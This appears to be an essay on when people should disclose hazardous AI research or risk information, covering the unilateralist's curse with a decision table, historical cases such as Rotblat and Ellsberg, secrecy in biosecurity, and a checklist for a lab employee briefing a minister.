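
MIRI also accepted that its secrecy would matter less if AGI was close, since developers would have little time to turn its theories into more powerful systems. By that reasoning, the policy is harder to justify in 2026 than it was in 2018. In 2023 MIRI turned towards persuading governments to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), its new chief executive wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy ever slowed AI down, because they don't know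 what MIRI withheld.

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up led by Connor Leahy, published its own policy in 2022, which sorted projects into secret, private and public. Leahy later criticised people who hide their beliefs about AI. The two positions are compatible, because a researcher can keep a method secret and still speak openly about her fears.

Some people want nearly all insights about AI to stay private among trusted safety researchers. They argue that far more people and money go into making AI powerful than into making it safe, so a published insight will probably speed up AI development more than safety research. Suppose safety research needs ten more years and dangerous AI is eight years away, so safety research will finish two years too late. If a published insight saves safety researchers one year and developers two, safety research will finish three years too late, even though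 the insight sped it up.

If the same insight saved safety researchers two years and developers six months, safety would be only half a year late. People can rarely estimate either number, so the argument relies heavily on assuming that developers usually gain more. A safety method is also of little use unless the people building the most powerful systems adopt it, and they can't adopt a method they haven't heard of. Supporters of the proposal also admit there is no good system for sharing research privately. A newcomer who doesn't know any trusted researchers would have to keep her ideas to herself, and others might waste years rediscovering them.

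The proposal is mainly about research, and its supporters still want people to explain to developers why their safety plans may fail. So it doesn't rule out warning an official that nobody knows how to control AI, though it might rule out showing him a new technique.

### Five people with the same secret

Suppose five people could each publish a result. All five want what is best for the world, but they disagree about whether publishing would help. Publishing would actually have a value of –1, where zero means no effect. The five estimate its value at –2.2, –1.5, –1.1, –0.5 and 0.3. Four keep quiet, and the fifth publishes. The outcome depended on the highest estimate, even though the average was exactly right.

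The unilateralist's curse is that the more people who can each publish something on their own, the more likely it is that at least one will do so mistakenly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model each person's estimate of the value of publishing as the true value plus a random error, typically about 1 in size. Nobody in the model is selfish or unusually careless. If the true value is –1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would help. The chance that at least one of five people makes this mistake is 1 – 0.84^5, or about 58%. With 20 people it is about 97%.

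The table applies the same assumptions to several ways of deciding. The useful disclosure has a true value of +1.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful disclosure goes ahead | Chance that a useful disclosure doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any of the five can publish, but only with an estimate above 1 | 11% | 3% |
| One person chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
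| A majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| The average of the five estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Any of the five can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

A veto reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic person now decides. Compared with a vote, a veto stops about 3 more of every 100 harmful disclosures, but it also blocks about 55 more of every 100 useful ones. If harmful and useful disclosures are equally common, a veto is better only if a harmful one does more than roughly 18 times as much damage as a useful one does good. That could easily be true of instructions for making a deadly pathogen, but it is much less likely for a briefing that tells officials a model has failed a safety test.

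Groups have overcome the curse before, as physicists did in 1940 with the committee that reviewed their uranium papers. In 1974 American biologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had no such group. In 1939 he realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say that this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. That probably gives him too much credit, since he correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. But he made the decision alone, and later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

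### Deciding without a vote

A speaker who is worried about sharing information can spread it by consulting people about it. She can reduce this risk by describing the information in general terms. For example, she could ask colleagues whether they would publish a method that makes models better at hacking, without saying what the method is.

Someone deciding whether to publish who can't consult anyone should remember that their decision matters only if everyone else has stayed silent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* works through this reasoning. Suppose five people each have an impression, for or against publishing, that is right 75% of the time. If one is in favour and four are against, the chance that publishing is a good idea is only 1 in 28. So a person in favour who imagines that the other four have decided against publishing should keep quiet.

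But if all five reason this way, the others can't tell from anyone's silence what that person thinks, and a useful result might never be published. The mathematical solution is for each person who favours publishing to do so at random, with a set probability. By the post's formulas, a harmful disclosure then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 76% if everyone follows their own impression. If they decide by majority vote, it goes ahead 10% of the time.

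Few people will decide whether to reveal a secret by tossing a coin, so a more practical rule is to publish only if the benefit seems clearly larger than any likely error in judging it, as in the second row of the table. The more people who could have published and haven't, the more certain a person should be of the benefit before publishing.

### When the majority is wrong

Bostrom and colleagues raise an awkward objection to their own advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless America's military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so he would have lost a vote on whether to do it.

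*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish to fit in already discourage people from acting alone, and that a rule of deferring to the group would discourage them further. It recommends that people who want somebody to keep quiet explain what harm they expect instead of citing a general principle. This is good advice for anyone objecting to a disclosure, but it is less helpful to a person deciding alone, who may not have thought of the harm.

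A reader replying to the post suggested thinking independently but acting together as a compromise. This works well for plans like releasing rabbits or changing the climate, because people can discuss them freely before anyone acts. Discussing an information hazard may itself cause the harm, so the compromise works only in a small, trusted group.

The reasoning behind the curse also assumes that everyone involved wants what is best for the world. Another reader pointed out that many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed. Similarly, a vote among a developer's executives would correct honest mistakes about the danger of publishing, but it would not remove their shared interest in hiding an embarrassing accident. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote might need to include the people a decision will affect, as well as those able to carry it out. For an AI accident,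 an outside evaluator or a regulator could represent the people affected.

### What secrecy does to a field

Critics within biosecurity, the effort to prevent engineered and natural pandemics, say the field treats much of its subject as too dangerous to discuss. As a result, they say, senior people disagree about what is safe to share and can't easily explain why without revealing the information in question. Newcomers learn to defer to them and concentrate on a short list of approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light.

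This makes the group's judgement worse. The vote in the table is reliable because the five people make mistakes independently. If four of them repeat what the fifth thinks, their unanimous vote will be wrong 16% of the time instead of 3%.

Secrecy also makes the field's advice harder to trust. The critics estimate that high-quality respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40bn, at $500 each, and last about five years. A government would want to know what threat justified the expense, but the people recommending the purchase might consider that too dangerous to reveal. An official who is told that the details of an AI risk are too dangerous to share can't tell whether the speaker has a good reason for secrecy or a weak argument.

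A grant-maker in biosecurity replied that dangerous information was only one cause of the silence. Writing things up takes time, and people worry about bad publicity and their relationships with donors. She thought these problems would be easier to fix. Secrecy about a real hazard can hide other reasons for keeping quiet, which may be true of AI developers too.

Secrecy harms regulators most directly, because they can't write a rule for a danger nobody has told them about. Shevlane and colleagues recommend a formal process for developers to report worrying test results to governments. Secrecy also leaves insiders answerable mainly to one another. Before Anthropic raised its estimate of one risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, senior people at the company had argued on both sides. The public knows about the disagreement only because Anthropic published the review that mentioned it.

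### Questions for a speaker

Suppose an employee of a frontier developer has seen test results showing that an unreleased model can do most of her team's work. She is due to meet a minister who is deciding whether to require outside testing. She could ask the following questions in order, since an early answer may settle what she should tell the minister.

1. Does the minister already know? If he has seen the same results, telling him again adds little, though her emphasis could still draw his attention to them. If he knows only that AI can write software, the news could change his mind about how powerful it is.

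2. What could he do with the information? A minister with no budget for AI can do little to speed it up. One who controls a large computing programme could order his own version. She should also consider whom he will tell, since a rival developer could make much more use of her results than he could.

3. Can she make the point about safety without it? She can explain that nobody outside the company has tested its newest model without mentioning any scores. If the minister won't see the urgency unless he knows what the model can do, she can say that it does much of the work of the people who build it. He doesn't need to know how the company trained it.

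4. Whom should she ask? She needs people who are likely to disagree with each other, and at least one who would gain nothing from her silence. She may also need a lawyer, if she has promised her employer confidentiality. She should describe the kind of information she has before deciding whether to share the details. If most of them object, she should have a strong reason for going ahead, such as evidence that they are protecting themselves.

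5. What will happen if she says nothing? If the company is about to give the minister a full report, waiting costs little. If he will decide next week and nobody else plans to tell him, her silence may mean that no outsider tests the model before the company puts it to work.
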